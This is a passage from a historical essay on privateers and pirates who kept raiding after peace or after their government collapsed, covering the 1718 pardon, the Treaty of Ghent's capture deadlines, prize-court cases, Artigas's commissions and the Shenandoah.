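The proclamation promised to pardon piracies committed before 5 January 1718. To qualify, a pirate had to surrender by 5 September 1718 to a secretary of state or to the governor or deputy governor of a colony. The eight months between the two dates gave crews time to hear the news and reach a port, but the pardon did not cover piracies they committed in the meantime. A crew on a long cruise could easily have taken a ship in mid-January before hearing of the offer. In July 1718 the government moved the cut-off for pardonable acts to 23 July, and a second proclamation later extended the deadline for surrender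 to 1 July 1719.

The king set bounties on those who refused, starting on 6 September 1718 and payable only if a court convicted the prisoner. The bounty was £100 for a pirate commander, £40 for a lieutenant, master, boatswain, carpenter or gunner, £30 for a lesser officer and £20 for an ordinary crewman. A pirate who handed over his own captain would get £200, twice what an outsider would get.

The offer had two serious faults. In November 1717 the government's own lawyers pointed out that the proclamation promised a pardon but did not grant one. Governors had no power to grant it until the following July, so men who surrendered early had to wait, and some probably went back to robbing ships in the meantime. The lawyers also advised that surrendering pirates would not automatically forfeit their goods, but the owners of stolen property could still reclaim it. In March 1718 the lieutenant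 governor of Bermuda reported the pirates as saying that, without a guarantee that they could keep what they had taken, "we have ventured our necks for nothing".

Jennings accepted the pardon and went back to Jamaica, where he ran into this problem. Two French merchants sued over their lost ships, and the authorities gave one of them the £1,500 bond that Jennings had provided when Hamilton commissioned him. The bond could thus still be used against him more than three years after he first broke its terms. Jennings argued that the king's proclamation had forgiven his crimes, and in December 1719 he won his appeal and got the bond back. By then no other pirates had come in to take the pardon, and people in Jamaica blamed the case.

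### Surrenders, relapses and Hornigold the pirate hunter

Captain Vincent Pearse of the navy reached Nassau in February 1718. He could not pardon anyone, but he gave certificates to pirates who surrendered, and his list has 209 names, including Hornigold's. Pearse had seized Charles Vane, a captain who opposed the pardon, but Hornigold and others persuaded him to let Vane go as a sign of good faith. Threats from the pirates forced Pearse to leave in April, so he was in a poor position to count how many returned to piracy. By June he thought that at least 20 of the 209 had done so, but Wilson is certain that the true number was much higher.

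Some pardoned pirates relapsed much later. John Rose Archer had sailed with Edward Teach, known as Blackbeard, and taken the pardon in South Carolina. He then joined another pirate crew and became its quartermaster. The authorities in Boston hanged him in June 1724.

The first royal governor of the Bahamas, Woodes Rogers, landed in July 1718 with soldiers and three navy ships. Private investors had put about £11,000 into the expedition. Vane set fire to a captured French ship and escaped with about 90 men, while about 300 others submitted. Rogers and his partners gave former pirates other work and let them keep their plunder, and Wilson credits this with much of the pardon's eventual success.

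But the last of the navy ships had left by mid-September, and disease killed many of the people Rogers had brought with him. He needed fighting men who knew the islands, and the best available were former pirates, so he sent Hornigold after Vane. Hornigold failed to catch him but later brought in John Auger and several others who had accepted the pardon and gone back to piracy. Auger's name had been on Pearse's list too. Rogers hanged him and seven others that December. Hornigold now had roughly the same authority to attack pirates that a governor had given Jennings in 1715, but unlike Jennings, he used it for that purpose.

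### Did peace turn privateers into pirates?

According to Woodard, the Royal Navy discharged 36,000 men, nearly three-quarters of its strength, within two years of the treaty. Writers cite this figure more often than any other to show the effect of peace. HistoryNet gives it too, and adds that the navy had paid many of its sailors in IOUs, which they could sell only at a steep discount. Neither passage shows where the number came from, so their agreement does little to confirm it. The figure also counts navy sailors rather than privateers, for whom HistoryNet gives only "many thousands".

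Figures for pirates are even less reliable. James Logan, a Philadelphia merchant, reported nearly 800 at New Providence in October 1717, based on what he heard from sailors whom pirates had captured in Delaware Bay. In March 1718 the lieutenant governor of Bermuda passed on a report of no more than 200 there and on neighbouring Harbour Island. The pardon can explain some of the drop, but men were also constantly leaving on cruises, and neither figure came from a systematic count. Even if there were 800 pirates and all had come from the navy, they would have been about one in 45 of the men it discharged. Unemployment on that scale may have made recruiting easy, but very few of the men who lost their jobs joined the pirates at Nassau.

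The timing also fits the claim poorly. The navy discharged these men between 1713 and 1715, but in 1714 the lieutenant governor of Bermuda knew of only three pirate crews in the Bahamas. The surge came in 1716, after the treasure fleet sank. Wilson accepts that unemployment contributed to it, but gives more weight to local quarrels in the Caribbean. Besides the wrecks and Hamilton's recall, he points to Spanish attacks on the British logwood cutters in the Bay of Campeche, many of whom were former Jamaican raiders. A merchant wrote in June 1716 that most of the cutters who escaped had turned pirate or gone to the wrecks.

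Court records from Boston suggest that later recruits often came from merchant ships. Eight of Bellamy's men stood trial there in 1717, after a storm wrecked his ship and one of his prizes on Cape Cod. According to their own statements or those of witnesses, seven of them had joined him from vessels he captured. Some were plainly unwilling, including Thomas Davis, whom Bellamy kept because he was a carpenter and unmarried. The court acquitted him. Others were less reluctant than they claimed. John Shuan said he had gone aboard because he was ill and the pirates' doctor offered to treat him, but a witness had heard him declare himself a pirate at a time when the crew was forcing nobody to join.

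Two men tried in 1724 are even clearer cases. William White, who was hanged in Boston alongside Archer, was about 22, so he was about 11 when the war ended. William Taylor, convicted with them, said he was on his way to Virginia to be sold as a servant when he met the pirates.

The usual explanation can still account for some of this. A sailor who lost his place on a privateer in 1713 would naturally have looked for work on a merchant ship, and a court that recorded which ship he was taken from had no need to ask what he did in the war. Peace may also have made merchant sailors more willing to join pirate crews. Pocketmags' *The Pirate Republic* reports that wages fell after the treaty and that many captured men changed sides at once. World History Encyclopedia mentions harsh conditions on merchant and naval ships as another motive, but sailors had put up with those before 1713, so they cannot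 explain the timing by themselves.

The trials are also a small and biased sample, since they cover only men who were caught. University of Strathclyde's *The pirates we know are the ones who got caught* (2023) takes its title from a remark by Wilson. The captured men also had a strong reason to tell a court that pirates had forced them off an honest ship.

The argument that peace caused the piracy is therefore stronger for seamen left idle than for privateers who simply kept raiding. Hornigold comes closest to being such a privateer, but his service as a privateer is a guess. Jennings certainly held a commission, but Hamilton issued it more than two years after the peace.

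## 1815: ships captured after the Treaty of Ghent

Jennings knew about the peace when he robbed the Spanish camp more than two years after it. Many captains at the end of the War of 1812 had a better excuse, because they had not heard that the war was over. American and British negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814, but the news could travel no faster than a sailing ship, and some captains were on the far side of the world.

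Both governments also had to ratify the treaty. They exchanged ratifications in Washington at eleven at night on 17 February 1815, according to The London Gazette, the British government's official newspaper. A naval captain carried the American ratification across the Atlantic and reached the Foreign Office in London on the evening of 13 March, so the British government did not know for 24 days that the war was over. According to Scriptorium's *Concluding Operations*, fighting at sea continued much as before until the news reached the ships. In early 1815, the American privateer *Chasseur* captured the schooner *St. Lawrence*.

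A treaty ordinarily took effect from the day of signing once the governments had ratified it, as the American jurist James Kent explained in *Of Truces, Passports, and Treaties of Peace*, a lecture in his *Commentaries on American Law*. Under that rule, both sides would have had to return every ship they took after 24 December. The negotiators at Ghent instead agreed in Article 1 that hostilities would end only at ratification, so the eight weeks after the signing still counted as wartime.

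### Six deadlines

Article 2 of the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* (govinfo) required both governments, immediately after ratification, to send orders to stop fighting. Because the orders would arrive at different times, the article divided the seas into six zones and set a time limit in days for each. Any ship captured after the limit for its zone had to be returned with its cargo.

| Where the capture took place | Days after ratification | Last day for a capture the captor could keep |
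|---|---|---|
| North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 | 1 March 1815 |
| Rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| Atlantic from the equator south to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| All other seas south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
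| All other seas | 120 | 17 June |

These dates do not count 17 February as day one. Kent reports that jurists long disputed whether such a count should include the first day. Counting it would make every deadline one day earlier.

Article 2 did not require anyone to return a ship taken before the deadline. An American privateer that captured a British merchant ship off New York on 28 February could keep it, although the two countries had been at peace for eleven days. Article 1 had already ended hostilities, so the deadlines did not permit anyone to go on fighting. They settled only who owned ships taken before the captors could reasonably have heard about the peace.

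The treaty's time limits were fairly realistic for the North Atlantic but too short for the East Indies. When the ratification reached London, six days remained before the deadline in the British and Irish Channels, enough to warn at least the ships in or near port.

### The *Peacock* and the *Nautilus*

The last naval action of the war took place in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra, on 30 June 1815. The American ship, USS *Peacock*, was a navy sloop-of-war, not a privateer. Its crew also gained from captures, having earned prize money on an earlier cruise, but its captain, Lewis Warrington, answered to the navy rather than to private owners. Article 2 applied equally to navy ships and privateers.

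The *Peacock* had sailed from New York on 23 January, 25 days before the exchange of ratifications. In the strait it met the *Nautilus*, a brig belonging to the East India Company, the British trading company that ruled much of India. According to the USS Constitution Museum's *A Parting Shot* (2015), the *Peacock* was flying British colours and the *Nautilus* had just received official confirmation of the peace. The brig's commander, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, saw no reason to fear what looked like a British ship, so he sent his master across in a boat with the news. He then saw the *Peacock*'s crew hurry on deck and take the boat in tow.

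Warrington suspected a trick and demanded that the brig lower its flag, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) I*. The British refused. The *Peacock* fired a broadside that killed or wounded fifteen men, and when Warrington boarded the brig, he found that the news was true. He released the brig. According to the Command's *June 30*, he repaired it first. About a year after he got home, a court of inquiry in Boston cleared him of all blame.

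His suspicion was understandable, since he was flying a false flag himself. But he apparently found convincing proof as soon as he went aboard, and the *Peacock* had 24 guns to the brig's 14. He would probably have risked little by asking to see the proof before he fired.

Warrington's belief did not affect who owned the brig. The Sunda Strait is about six degrees south of the equator, so the 90-day limit applied. It had expired on 18 May, 43 days before he captured the brig. Even under the 120-day limit, which covered the seas north of the equator outside the Atlantic, he would have been 13 days late.

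Warrington could not have known these dates, because they all depended on a ratification that happened after he sailed. Official word had only just reached the British ship *Nautilus*, near Java, 133 days after the ratification, which suggests that 90 days was too short for the news to get there. A captain in those waters could lose a prize because of a deadline he had no way of learning about.

In the Indian Ocean that spring, the *Peacock* had captured and burned three other ships, including the British merchant ship *Union*, which carried sugar. The Naval History and Heritage Command does not give exact dates for these captures. If any of them came after the deadline, the ship could not be returned because it had been burned. Article 2 did not provide compensation for lost ships, or anything for the fifteen men on the *Nautilus*.

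### A privateer's prize in a British court

Kent describes the case of the *Legal Tender*, which a British vice-admiralty court at Halifax, Nova Scotia, heard in April 1815. An American privateer had captured a British ship before the deadline, without knowing of the peace. After the deadline, a British warship recaptured the ship before the privateer's men had brought it into port. The warship's captain had not heard of the peace either.

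During the war the British owner would have had a good claim to the ship, because no prize court had condemned it. The Halifax court still ruled for the American privateer, because he held the ship lawfully when the peace took effect and the British navy had no right to take it from him by force after that.

The general principle was that each side kept whatever it held when the peace took effect, unless the treaty provided otherwise. Kent also concluded that peace gave a captor full title to a ship even if no court had condemned it. This was a large exception to the usual requirement that a privateer take his prize to court. The result was hard on the British owner, who lost his ship for good because his own navy had recaptured it too late.

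### Who pays for a mistake

A captured ship that is still afloat is fairly easy to return. If the captor has burned or sunk the ship, somebody has to bear the loss, and the main writers on the law of nations disagreed about who should.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius dealt with the problem in *On Faith During the Continuance of War*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise. He was writing about truces, but later jurists applied the same reasoning to peace treaties. A truce bound the two governments as soon as they made it, but it bound their subjects only after it had been publicly announced and the news had had time to reach each place. Subjects who broke the truce before then would not be punished, but the governments had to "repair the damages".

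Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, wrote in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a captain should not suffer for breaking a truce he had not heard of, but that his government had to return any ship he had captured. If the captain sank an enemy ship just after a truce began, however, Vattel thought neither the captain nor his government owed the owner anything, because the government could not have told him sooner. He considered the loss an accident that the owner had to bear. But captains who were ignorant through their own fault had to pay for the damage. Later in the book Vattel applied the same approach to peace treaties, excusing military men who acted before they had "authentic information" of the peace.

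Oddly, Vattel's rule meant that a captain who suspected the war might be over would have to give back a ship he captured but would owe nothing for one he sank, provided nobody could blame him for not knowing. This was unlikely to tempt a privateer, who earned nothing from a sunken ship. It mattered more for a warship on a long cruise, like the *Peacock*, which burned its prizes instead of sending them home. Grotius's rule put the cost on the governments, which at least had some control over how quickly the news went out.

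An English court faced the question in the case of the *Mentor*, an American ship that British warships took and destroyed off Delaware Bay in 1783. Hostilities had officially ended, but neither crew knew it. The American owner first sued the man who had done the damage, and lost. Ten years later the owner sued the admiral who had commanded the British squadron. Sir William Scott (later Lord Stowell), the judge of the High Court of Admiralty, rejected that claim too in 1799.

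Kent gives Scott's reasons. The admiral had been thirty leagues (about ninety nautical miles) away and knew nothing about the attack. Scott could find no case in which a prize court had held someone so remote from the act liable. The right person to sue was the officer who had destroyed the ship. He could be liable for damages even if he had not known about the peace, but in that case his own government ought to cover the cost.

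This is a sensible way to decide who pays. The victim can claim from the person who caused the loss, and that person can claim from the government that failed to inform him in time. It did not help the owner of the *Mentor*, because an earlier judge had rejected a claim against the person Scott considered liable. Sixteen years after losing the ship, the owner had received nothing. Kent thought the owner should have appealed the first decision if it was wrong. He could reconcile the two decisions only by supposing that prize courts had wide discretion and followed no fixed rule.

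A government could give back a privateer's prize even though the owners had paid for the voyage and so had more at stake than a naval officer. Kent cites the *Schooner Peggy*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a treaty could sacrifice rights that citizens had already acquired in war. In the earlier case *Ware v. Hylton*, one justice had said that a government that sacrificed such rights owed its citizens compensation.

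### News from the enemy: the *Swineherd*

A captain could also learn of the peace and still capture a ship weeks before the deadline. Kent thought such a capture should be void. He followed the French jurist Émérigon, who reasoned that everyone is presumed to have heard the news by the deadline, and that if presumed knowledge is enough to void a capture, actual knowledge certainly should be.

The Council of Prizes in Paris, France's highest prize authority, did not apply that reasoning to the *Swineherd*. The French privateer *Bellona* captured this British ship in 1801, after Britain and France had signed preliminary articles of peace. Before the capture, news of the British king's proclamation announcing the signature had repeatedly reached the *Bellona*. The captors took the ship to the Isle of France, now Mauritius, where a court condemned it. The Council still upheld the condemnation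 in 1803.

The council reasoned that the captain did not have to treat the proclamation as reliable evidence because it had come without French confirmation. It also relied on the agreement's five-month limit for ending hostilities in the Indian seas, which had not yet passed. It isn't clear whether either reason would have been enough alone. If the deadline settled the matter, the council did not need to ask what the captain had heard. The French jurist Merlin, who published the arguments at length, declined to say whether he agreed with the result.

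The council's caution about enemy news had some basis. The crew of a merchant ship facing capture had every reason to say the war was over, whether or not it was, and a captain in the Indian Ocean had no quick way to check. But a rule that only his own side's word counted would let him ignore good information and keep taking prizes until a French ship happened to arrive. Because a privateer earned his income from prizes, he had a financial reason to remain unconvinced. The same problem arose in 1865, when the captain of a Confederate raider doubted enemy reports of his side's defeat.

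Warrington and the captain of the *Bellona* each heard from the enemy that peace had been made, and attacked anyway. The French captors kept their prize because they were still within the time allowed, while Warrington had to give his back. If the negotiators at Ghent had also allowed five months for the Indian seas, the period would have run until 17 July, and Warrington could have tried the argument that succeeded in Paris.

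### Fixed dates and messengers

To apply Article 2, a judge needed to know only where and when the capture took place. He didn't have to find out what the captain had heard from other ships or whether the captain had believed it. Because the deadlines were fixed, a late or missing message could not change who owned a ship. The Treaty of Madrid had relied much more on messages, and London's message was slow to reach Modyford in Jamaica.

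Article 9 of the Treaty of Ghent made peace with Indigenous nations depend partly on notice. Each government promised to end its wars with these nations and restore the possessions and rights they had held in 1811, but only if they agreed to stop fighting once they received notice of the ratification.

The deadlines did not stop anyone from firing. They could deter only a captain who knew about the peace and when the deadlines fell, and he would usually have known to stop anyway. Captains who unknowingly took ships after the deadline lost their prizes afterwards. This protected shipowners fairly well but did nothing for the crew of the *Nautilus*, who could have been saved only by a message that arrived in time and that Warrington believed. A stop order sent to software can also arrive too late.

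This system harmed people who lost ships between the ratification and the deadline. A lawyer in an American privateering case from the same war, reproduced on OpenJurist, argued that a prize taken after the end of hostilities was invalid regardless of what the captor knew, unless the treaty had a clause "to prolong hostilities at sea". Article 2 in effect did this, since shipowners could still lose their property for up to four months after the peace.

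A shorter period would have saved more merchant ships, but more captains who could not have known the war was over would have lost their prizes, and there would have been more disputes over who should pay for the ships they had destroyed. Dividing the seas into zones reduced the problem. If the 120 days had applied everywhere, captors could have kept ships they seized off New York as late as mid-June, months after the news had reached the American coast.

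Courts sometimes excused a missed date. Kent describes a licence to trade with the enemy that ran until 29 September. The ship left the foreign port on 4 October, but the goods had been on board since 12 September and the holder had acted in good faith, so an English court accepted the voyage as lawful. But when another merchant altered a licence to bring a cargo from Bordeaux so that it covered a different French port, the English admiralty court condemned both the ship and the cargo.

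## Raiders whose government had fallen: Artigas's privateers and the Shenandoah

The Treaty of Ghent could set deadlines for captures because both governments still existed to sign it. A captain whose government had collapsed had no such treaty to follow, and often no one to send him orders. José Artigas, who led a revolt in what is now Uruguay, issued commissions that captains were still using in 1820, the year he lost the war and went into exile. The Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* burned American whaling ships in June 1865, more than two months after Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army.

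### Commissions from a leader without a port

Artigas led the Banda Oriental, the territory east of the Uruguay River, against Spain and then against Portugal, whose army invaded from Brazil in 1816. Matteo explains in *Aspectos navales del Proceso Independentista de Uruguay y la región* that Artigas turned to privateers because he could not afford an ocean-going navy. The first two, the *Sabeyro* and the *Valiente*, went out in mid-1816 to support his troops on the river. Portuguese troops entered Montevideo, his main port, on 20 January 1817, and later took Colonia, the other harbour where his captains had brought their prizes. Artigas kept signing commissions for ships he never saw, working from Purificación, his camp far up the river.

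Thomas Halsey, the American consul in Buenos Aires, sent many of these commissions to the United States. Some Baltimore captains accepted them. Trade there had declined after the War of 1812, and many captains had privateering experience. A commission from Artigas let a captain attack both Spanish and Portuguese ships, while Buenos Aires licensed attacks only on Spanish ones (Hopkins, *For Freedom and Profit*, 2008). Matteo puts the number of ships under Artigas's flag at almost 70 by mid-1817. That looks high, because Head, in *Independence on the Quarterdeck*, counts only a little over forty privateers that sailed from Baltimore for all the Spanish American governments between 1816 and 1820, although captains also fitted out ships elsewhere.

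Artigas's rules were fairly strict on paper. A captain had to give security for his conduct and carry three documents, one of which stated how long his permission lasted. The only such letter of marque Matteo knows of is a certified copy of the one Artigas issued to John Clark of the *Fortuna* on 19 November 1817, ten months after Montevideo fell.

In practice, Artigas could not have known who held his commissions. Portugal got Halsey replaced as consul by accusing him of selling blank commissions for his own profit, which Matteo calls normal for the time. In *Mr. Swift, Portuguese consul, to Mr. McCulloch, collector*, a letter of December 1818, Portugal's consul in Baltimore complained that the schooner *Alerta* had received its commission at sea from an officer of the *Fortuna*, then refitted in Baltimore as a warship. The consul was not neutral, but he said a grand jury had heard ample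 testimony about it. He wanted James McCulloch, the port's customs collector, to detain the schooner. Hopkins lists McCulloch among the possible silent investors in Baltimore's privateers.

Once Artigas had lost his ports, his captains needed somewhere else to take their prizes. They tried Buenos Aires, but its government opposed Artigas and sent captured Portuguese ships back to Montevideo. They used American ports until Spain and Portugal pressured Washington, then moved to Venezuela and the Caribbean islands. Some captains transferred a prize's cargo to their own ship, burned the prize and sold the goods wherever they could.

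### The last ships under Artigas's flag

The Portuguese defeated Artigas for the last time at Tacuarembó on 22 January 1820. That September he crossed into Paraguay, where he lived until he died thirty years later. In July 1821 an assembly in his old territory voted to join the Portuguese kingdom.

Some of his captains had already found other employers. John Danels of Baltimore, the best known of them, joined Simón Bolívar's navy in late 1819 or early 1820. But the *Arraganta*, which had left Baltimore in 1819 under the name *Columbia*, was still cruising with Artigas's papers. Its crew captured the *Antelope*, a Spanish slave ship, off the coast of Africa. The *Arraganta* was then wrecked on the coast of Brazil, and its first officer, John Smith, took command of the *Antelope*. In June 1820, five months after Tacuarembó, an American customs vessel stopped the ship off Florida with more than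 280 captive Africans on board.

The date of the last cruise is uncertain. Uruguay's Comisión Nacional Archivo Artigas (2005), which publishes Artigas's official papers, dates his privateering war from 1816 to 1821, so the raiding may have continued for some months after he went into exile. Matteo names William Nutter as the last captain to fly Artigas's flag, but gives no date. According to Hopkins, most of the revolutionary governments had stopped issuing commissions by late 1819. Any ship still cruising in 1821 was probably using a commission that Artigas had signed before he lost his army.

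### Cartagena

Cartagena, a port in what is now Colombia, also commissioned privateers against Spain, and it fell much more suddenly. A Spanish army captured it in December 1815 after a long siege. That month Joseph Almeida, a captain from Baltimore, sailed into the harbour expecting to sell his cargo in a rebel city. The Spanish seized his ship and jailed him. Head quotes him as later saying that resentment over this had "carried me into the South American service".

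Almeida had come to Cartagena as a merchant, so his case is little evidence of what the city's privateers did with their commissions. After his release he took commissions from Buenos Aires and later from Venezuela, both of which still had governments. Luis Aury, who had commanded Cartagena's privateers, escaped to Haiti with some of the ships. He looked for other rebel governments to represent rather than keep raiding in the name of a city that Spain now held. By the end of 1817 he was issuing commissions himself on Amelia Island in Spanish Florida.

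How the two governments fell probably affected their captains. Cartagena's privateers lost their home port, prize court and government together, and anyone who called there would have found out at once. Artigas lost his ports about three years before his final defeat. His captains had learned to manage without them by then, so the defeat would have changed little for a captain on the African coast.

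### Two piracy trials

Aury called himself Brigadier of the Mexican Republic and Generalissimo of the Floridas. American troops took Amelia Island from him in December 1817, but he still granted a commission there to a ship called the *Young Spartan*. In April 1818 its crew stopped the *Norberg*, a Danish merchant ship, although Denmark was not at war with Mexico or any of the Spanish American rebels. Their second officer hid some Spanish papers in a locker and pretended to discover them. The crew seized the ship on this pretext and left the Danes on an island off Cuba. The second officer then sailed the *Norberg* to Savannah, Georgia, where he posed as its Danish captain.

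A jury convicted the *Young Spartan*'s first lieutenant, an American named Ralph Klintock, of piracy. In *United States v. Klintock*, his lawyers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that Aury's commission protected him. They also argued that the piracy law of 1790 did not apply to an American who joined a foreign ship and robbed only foreigners. The court had seemed to accept something like the second argument two years earlier, in *United States v. Palmer*.

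Chief Justice John Marshall rejected both arguments in February 1820. He wrote that Aury could not issue commissions for a Mexican republic "of whose existence we know nothing", or for Florida, which belonged to Spain. He also thought the facts proved that the crew had meant to rob the *Norberg*, and that no commission could excuse that. He limited *Palmer* to ships that really belonged to foreigners and sailed under the flag of a recognised state. Any nation could try a crew "acknowledging obedience to no government whatever" under its own laws.

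This second point was a serious danger to any captain whose government had disappeared. He and his crew no longer had a government that could protest if another country tried them, or that might retaliate, as the Confederacy later did.

Marshall left open whether a person who relied in good faith on a commission like Aury's could be guilty of piracy. A federal court in Georgia faced a version of this question that December, when John Smith went on trial for the *Arraganta*'s captures.

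In *United States v. Smith*, heard in the U.S. District Court for Georgia, prosecutors charged Smith with piracy against a Portuguese ship, a French schooner and the *Antelope*. The charge over the schooner concerned a rope and an awning, together worth 25 dollars. Smith had a captain's commission signed by Artigas and a copy of the *Arraganta*'s commission, with the usual instructions. The ship's original commission had been lost in the wreck.

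The court told the jury that Smith was not a pirate if he had acted in good faith and within the limits of his commissions, "even if the papers were not in fact genuine". The *Arraganta* had a right to stop the French schooner because it was carrying munitions to an enemy port, and Smith had formally protested against the stop. As an American, he might have broken the law by serving Artigas at all, but that was a separate offence with its own penalty. The jury acquitted him.

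Artigas had been in Paraguay for about three months by then. In the published report of the trial, Smith's lawyers nevertheless call him an officer of an independent government, and the report records no argument about whether that government still existed when he was captured. The answer probably would not have changed the verdict, because if a captain could rely in good faith on a forged commission, he could presumably rely on a real one from a recently defeated leader.

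The two decisions are easy to reconcile because the court cared more about what the men had done than about whether anyone backed their papers. Klintock's shipmates planted evidence and impersonated their victims, while Smith followed the instructions he carried. This approach was reasonable in a criminal trial, since it would be harsh to hang a man because a government had collapsed across an ocean. But it gave a captain at sea no strong legal reason to find out whether his government had survived, and he might even be safer not knowing.

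### Who kept the prizes

An honest captain could escape a piracy conviction and still lose everything he had captured. Danels sailed in 1818 with two commissions, one from Buenos Aires and one from Artigas, although international law forbade a captain to hold both. He said he had sent the Buenos Aires commission back on a passing ship. Officials in Buenos Aires declared him a pirate and seized a $10,000 bond, according to Head. That year he took two dozen ships in about three months, nearly all Portuguese. One, the *Gran Para*, carried $300,000 in coin, which he deposited in a Baltimore bank. The Portuguese consul sued for the money and won, because Danels had fitted out his ship in Baltimore in breach of American neutrality. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1822.

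In March 1819 Danels captured a Spanish warship, the *Nereyda*, and took it to Margarita, an island off Venezuela. The prize court there, which had a reputation for examining captures loosely, condemned the ship within weeks. Spain sued for the *Nereyda* when Danels brought it to Baltimore. In 1823 Justice Joseph Story ruled for Spain, partly because a court in Venezuela had no authority over a prize taken under Artigas's commission. Even if the litigation recognized Artigas's right to wage war at sea, as Matteo believes, it did Danels little good, because by then no court anywhere could have given him title under that commission.

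Sailors from another privateer had meanwhile seized his own ship, the *Irresistible*, at Margarita in 1819, with help from some of his crew. They turned to piracy and robbed ships of all nations. The ship had sailed under a commission from Artigas, but the commission did not cover the mutineers. American authorities caught most of them after they reached Maryland, and a court in Richmond sentenced the ringleaders to death.

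### The *Shenandoah* in the Bering Sea

The *Shenandoah* was a navy ship, not a privateer. The Confederate government owned it, and its captain, James Waddell, was a naval officer. But it did much the same work as a privateer, because Waddell's job was to destroy American merchant shipping. Confederate agents had secretly bought the ship in Britain, where it was called the *Sea King*, and turned it into a warship in October 1864. A faulty propeller forced Waddell to stop in Melbourne, Australia, for three weeks of repairs, as Klein writes for the History Channel's website. He left on 18 February 1865 and headed for the North Pacific, where American whalers worked far from any telegraph.

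Lee surrendered at Appomattox, Virginia, on 9 April, and Union cavalry captured Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, on 10 May. Waddell did not reach the Bering Sea until June. On the 22nd his crew burned two whalers from New Bedford, the *Euphrates* and the *William Thompson*. According to *The Final Gun* (Hughes, 2015), the captain of the *William Thompson* told the *Shenandoah*'s officers that Abraham Lincoln had been assassinated in April.

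Waddell also saw newspapers confirming that Richmond, the Confederate capital, had fallen. They also reported that the government had moved to Danville, Virginia, and that Davis had declared he would fight on (Far Outliers, 2022). Davis had made that declaration on 4 April, five days before Lee surrendered, and had been a prisoner for six weeks by the time Waddell acted on it.

Between 25 and 28 June, Waddell's crew burned fifteen whalers and released three others on bond, which meant that each captain signed a promise that the ship's owners would pay for it after the war. *Sea of Gray* (Chaffin, 2006) describes 28 June, when the crew made ten of these captures in the Bering Strait. The crew had so many prisoners that they towed some behind the ship in boats.

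Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War* gives the *Shenandoah*'s total as 38 captured ships, 24 of them taken in one week in June. Waddell had also burned the whaler *Abigail* in the Sea of Okhotsk in late May. He therefore took 25 ships after April 1865, about two-thirds of his captures.

### Which reports Waddell believed

Waddell's reading of the newspapers was defensible, at least in June. Other governments had kept fighting after losing their capitals, and Davis had said that his would too. The rest of the news came from the captains of ships that Waddell was about to burn, and he had as much reason to distrust them as the captain of the *Bellona* had to distrust enemy news of peace in 1801. Waddell had less to gain from doubt than that captain did, because burning a whaler earned him no prize money. But a naval officer who gave up because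 of a false report would have been disgraced.

Still, the papers were more than two months old and contained mostly bad news for his side. Instead of burning the ships, he could have hedged by bonding them all, which meant releasing each one in exchange for its owners' promise to pay the Confederate government. If that government had fallen, the promises would have been worthless and the whalers would have kept their ships. But bonding would also have let the whaling fleet go back to work, which his superiors had sent him to prevent. He seems to have used bonds mostly to get rid of prisoners.

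In July he turned south, planning to slip into San Francisco Bay at night, capture the Union ironclad stationed there and demand money from the city. On 2 August he met the *Barracouta*, a British merchant ship thirteen days out of San Francisco, whose newspapers confirmed that the Confederacy was finished. In his journal, quoted in Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020), Lieutenant William Whittle called it "the darkest day of my life".

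Waddell gave up raiding at once. He probably believed the news partly because it was much fresher than anything he had seen in June, and partly because it came from a neutral ship. He had no right to burn that ship, so its crew had little reason to deceive him.

Waddell's enemies did not know that he had stopped raiding. The University of Victoria's *CSS Shenandoah* describes how the American consul was still warning the governor of Vancouver Island about the ship that August. Waddell expected the Americans to try him for piracy if they caught him, so he stowed his guns below deck and sailed 17,000 miles to Liverpool without stopping at a port. On 6 November 1865 he surrendered there to the British authorities, who released the crew and handed the ship over to the United States.

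### The Geneva award

The United States blamed Britain for the damage done by the *Shenandoah*, the *Alabama* and several other Confederate ships built in British yards. In 1871 the two countries agreed to submit the dispute to five arbitrators, who met in Geneva and announced their decision on 14 September 1872.

*Arbitration Award and Despatch* reproduces the part of the award about the *Shenandoah*. The arbitrators found unanimously that Britain had not failed in its duties before the ship reached Melbourne. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after leaving Melbourne on 18 February 1865, because Britain had failed, by omission, in its duties as a neutral country. Mainly, the majority thought the authorities in Melbourne should have prevented Waddell from secretly recruiting sailors there.

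This made Britain liable for 29 captures, including all 25 made after April. The tribunal awarded the United States a single sum of $15,500,000 for all the Confederate ships, without specifying how much was for the whalers. *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)* notes that the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign.

Britain was liable from the day the ship left Melbourne, whether or not the Confederacy was still fighting, so the arbitrators did not need to decide when the Confederacy had ceased to exist or when Waddell should have realised it. Owners who lost ships to a captain unaware of a peace usually had to seek redress from his government, but Waddell no longer had one. The whalers' owners had a claim worth pursuing only because Britain, a solvent country, had helped him.

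### Nobody to call the ships home

Modyford could at least have tried to recall Morgan from Panama, but by the summer of 1865 no Confederate government remained to recall Waddell. In June James Bulloch, formerly the Confederacy's naval agent in England, wrote a letter telling Waddell to stop, and the British Foreign Office agreed to forward it to ports in the Pacific. But Waddell was in the Arctic, and he had burned the whalers before any letter could have reached him. If it had reached him, he would have had to decide whether a former agent, writing with a foreign government's help, could still give him orders.

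A captain in this position also had to decide what counted as the end of a government. Tindal's test, whether a ruler could still make war and peace, is sensible for a judge looking back but hard to apply from a ship. The Confederacy lost its capital, its main army and its president over about five weeks, and some of its troops were still in the field after that. Artigas lost his ports, his army and finally his country over more than three years. At almost any point, a captain could have found some evidence that his side was still fighting.

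An end date in the commission would have avoided much of this difficulty, because it works even when nobody is left to enforce it. Artigas's captains had one in their papers, but it could not help if the permission was due to outlast him. Waddell, as a naval officer, was expected to continue until ordered to stop. Software can have the same weakness when a company discontinues a product but leaves its access tokens valid.

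The claims against Artigas's captains also outlasted his government. Uruguay became independent in 1828, and its diplomats had to answer for captures made before the country existed. According to Matteo, they were still negotiating with the United States in 1846 over ships that Artigas's privateers had taken.

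## How states limited and then abolished privateering

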